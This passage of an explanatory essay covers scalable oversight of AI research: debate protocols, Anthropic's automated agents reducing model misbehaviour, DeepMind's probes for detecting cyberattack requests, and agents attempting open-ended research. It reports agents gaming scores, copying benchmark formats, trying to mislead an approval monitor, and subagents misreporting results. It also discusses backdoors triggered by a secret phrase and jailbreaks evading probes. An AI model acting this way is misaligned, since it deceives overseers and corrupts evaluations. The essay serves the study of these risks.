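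This solution requires evidence that is short enough to check. A claim that something exists often has such evidence, because the generator can show the object. A claim that something is absent, such as "this program contains no hidden weakness", covers every input and may have no short evidence. A reviewer also has to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can concentrate on hiding. Peer review seems easy partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake.

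Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that checking work is easier than doing it with the claim that checking is easy. A buyer may find it much easier to judge keyboards than to build a better one, yet be unable to tell whether a keyboard will hurt their wrists in five years. The first claim is often enough for ordinary delegation, where a buyer can accept some bad keyboards. Supervisors who must never approve a sabotaged system need the second claim to be true.

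A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum discussion of Leike's plan, objects that searching for proposals that look good to a human reviewer during training also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. AlphaEvolve similarly exploited flaws in the code that scored its solutions. A person can repair a polygon evaluator in an afternoon after seeing one impossible score, but a misled reviewer may see no such sign of error.

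### How debate extends what a weak judge can check

One response is to give the reviewer an AI assistant that looks for flaws. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike points out that people are bad at finding bugs in a large program but can much more easily judge whether a bug another model has reported is real.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

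To show what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time. They assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The range of questions that H can settle then depends on the rules:

- If H has to answer a question q by itself, it can settle the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.
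- If one system may submit an answer x for H to check, the questions are those where some x makes H accept. This is NP, and it is how the evaluators in the DeepMind systems work when their checks are fast.
- If Alice submits x and Bob replies with y, Alice wins only if she has an x that H accepts whatever y Bob chooses.
- If they take turns for a number of rounds that may grow polynomially with the length of the question, H can settle every problem in PSPACE.

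PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger, though nobody has proved this. The theorem follows from a known result that every PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of alternating claims, in which there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move, and so on until H accepts.

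Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers as an example. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to her total. At least one half must then be wrong, and Bob points to it. They repeat this until only one number is left:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Her counts for the two halves |
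|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 26 | 25 | 15 + 11 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 10 | 6 + 5 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 4 | 2 + 3 |
| 87–99 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 |
| 93–99 | 2 | 1 | 0 + 2 |
| 96–99 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 | – |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 99 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 99 = 9 × 11. If she had told the truth, every range Bob pointed to would have had the right count, and he would have lost. For numbers up to 300 bits, the debate would take about 300 rounds, although no computer could go through all 2<sup>300</sup> numbers.

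Debate could also help with claims that something does not exist, which checking a single answer cannot settle. If Alice claims that no arrangement has more than 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, Bob can refute her by showing one with 594. If Bob plays perfectly and has nothing to show, the claim must be true. But real debaters do not play perfectly. AI agents later found an arrangement of 604 spheres, but in May 2025 no known system could have produced one with 594, so Alice's false claim would have survived the debate.

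Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as analogies only. They also tested debate in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels, and two agents took turns revealing pixels to support competing answers. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them, and debate is much less useful if the debaters can invent evidence.

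Another weakness of the original protocol is that an honest debater might need an exponential number of steps to defend a true answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses this with protocols in which the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. The protocols also work for AI systems whose behaviour is partly random.

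Debate relies on two systems competing to find each other's errors, so neither has to be honest. The method would fail if they cooperated against the judge or shared a blind spot. Every debate must also end in a step that the judge can decide, such as whether 99 is prime. It is unclear what that step would be in a debate over whether a plan for aligning a powerful AI system is sound.

Mistakes shared by people and AI systems could be a problem even if no system intends to deceive. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) set aside sabotage and ask what else could go wrong when AI systems do alignment research. They argue that this research includes important "fuzzy" tasks, many of them hard to supervise, so the results could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then be confident that a new system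 was aligned when it was not. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* also focuses on the difficulty of evaluation, and on how some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others.

### Automated researchers with a fixed score

Anthropic tested AI agents on a part of alignment research that it could measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with harmful requests. For each, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to find a training method that reduced the behaviour in a small open-weight model.

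Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum and a leaderboard. Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator then ran three to five public benchmarks for the behaviour and calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved on each:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

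If the untrained model scored 0.4, the trained one scored 0.7 and the best possible score was 1, the method closed half the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, its arithmetic mean would be 40% but its geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the others. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

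The agents improved the score for all ten behaviours. The leading method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then tested selected methods in simulated conversations with Petri, an auditing tool, and the trained models did better in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents could optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

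On seven of the ten behaviours, the researchers compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of them, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

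The comparison favoured the agents because only they could see their scores and try again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably inflated it. Chen and colleagues therefore present the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

Some agents cheated, and a monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. In ten, it created training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the monitor that approved methods before training. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods reported in the results. The 2.4%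 includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the monitor may share blind spots with the agents.

This evaluator measured how the trained models behaved on selected prompts and in simulated conversations. It did not measure behaviour in real use, other capabilities, or whether the improvements would survive further training. It also could not detect failures for which nobody had built a benchmark. A lower sycophancy score supports the claim that the model is less sycophantic on these tests. Concluding that the model is aligned would be what Li calls "claim drift", the move from a claim the evidence supports to a stronger one it does not.

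The methods would not pass the deceptive-generator test. An agent's output is a trained model with billions of weights, and that model could behave well on every benchmark but badly when it encountered a secret phrase. The approval monitor read the training code and would probably catch a crude attempt, but a weakness planted through the random numbers, as in Leike's example, would be harder to spot. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined system could manipulate the evaluation.

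In an early experiment on a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to choose training data that would improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly stronger than Sonnet 5. It tested more than 50 solutions, and the best one used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The agent was optimising its Petri score in this experiment, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

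### AlphaEvolve and the detection of cyberattacks

Google DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve on a safety problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes using it to search for better *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal signals. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they use far less compute than having a second language model read every request.

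AlphaEvolve started from an existing design, the attention probe, and tried to reduce a weighted sum of false alarms and missed attacks. For the final comparison, the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. The test data deliberately differed from the training data. For example, some test prompts were hundreds of thousands of words long, while the training prompts were short. The columns on the right show the share of attacks that each probe missed:

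| Probe | Weighted test error | Long prompts | Known jailbreaks | Several messages | Attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 3.5% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| AlphaEvolve, early version | 2.9% | 7.8% | 42.3% | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| AlphaEvolve, later version | 2.5% | 4.8% | 11.3% | 32.1% | 27.6% |
| The researchers' chosen design | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 26.3% | 42.5% |

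The difference between AlphaEvolve's later version and the researchers' own design is not statistically significant. AlphaEvolve greatly improved on its starting point for long prompts but became worse at detecting known jailbreaks, which are standard tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Neither the training data nor the validation data included any jailbreaks. A single weighted score can hide such a loss. For example, the early version had a lower overall error than the attention probe but missed more than 40% of jailbreak attacks.

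Here the main adversary is the person who writes the attack, who can adapt to a probe, whereas a mathematical construction never changes after the evaluator has checked it. The researchers found that their methods did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. Even the static set of known jailbreaks got past every probe and language model they tested at least some of the time.

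The study influenced the probes that Google uses with Gemini. However, the researchers chose their own design for further experiments, and the main results do not show that Google deployed a design from AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind's May 2026 post lists "critical safety mitigations for frontier AI models" among the areas where AlphaEvolve has helped, but gives no figures or details. Its acknowledgements name three of the probe researchers, so the post may refer to the same work.

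### Research questions without a fixed score

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research that has no automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One asked about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was designed for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and access to graphics processors and the web. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

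The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers had to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

The two authors who reviewed the agents' papers rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. One agent had tested a few possible signals, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that agent's paper, called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers thought the agents' early ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents abandoned those ideas after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. In one run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

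The agents could also ask other AI systems for reviews. Over 15 rounds of revision, the system's built-in reviewer never accepted a paper and raised many of the problems the human experts later identified. In response, the agents mainly added qualifications and narrowed their claims. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at doing it, which would support Leike's general claim. But both papers under review were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. A proper test would need good papers, as well as bad ones written to be convincing.

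The human reviewers assessed quality, originality and clarity, which an automatic score would have missed. But they reviewed only two papers, knew that an AI system had written them, and had already answered the questions in their own way. The review also does not show whether experts would catch a deliberately hidden flaw in a well-written paper. The researchers found no significant cheating, though subagents misreported results five times and the main agent caught each case.

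A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had most of the same problems. It used its whole budget in just over two days, leaving little for a larger experiment or for writing the paper.

Claude Opus 4.8 did well in Anthropic's study and badly in the NeurIPS study. In Anthropic's study, an agent got a score soon after each 30-minute training run and could see which of its ideas had worked. In the NeurIPS study, the agent had to decide for itself whether a failed experiment meant that the idea was wrong or that the experiment was too small. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the score. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of developing advanced AI requires open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-defined scores.
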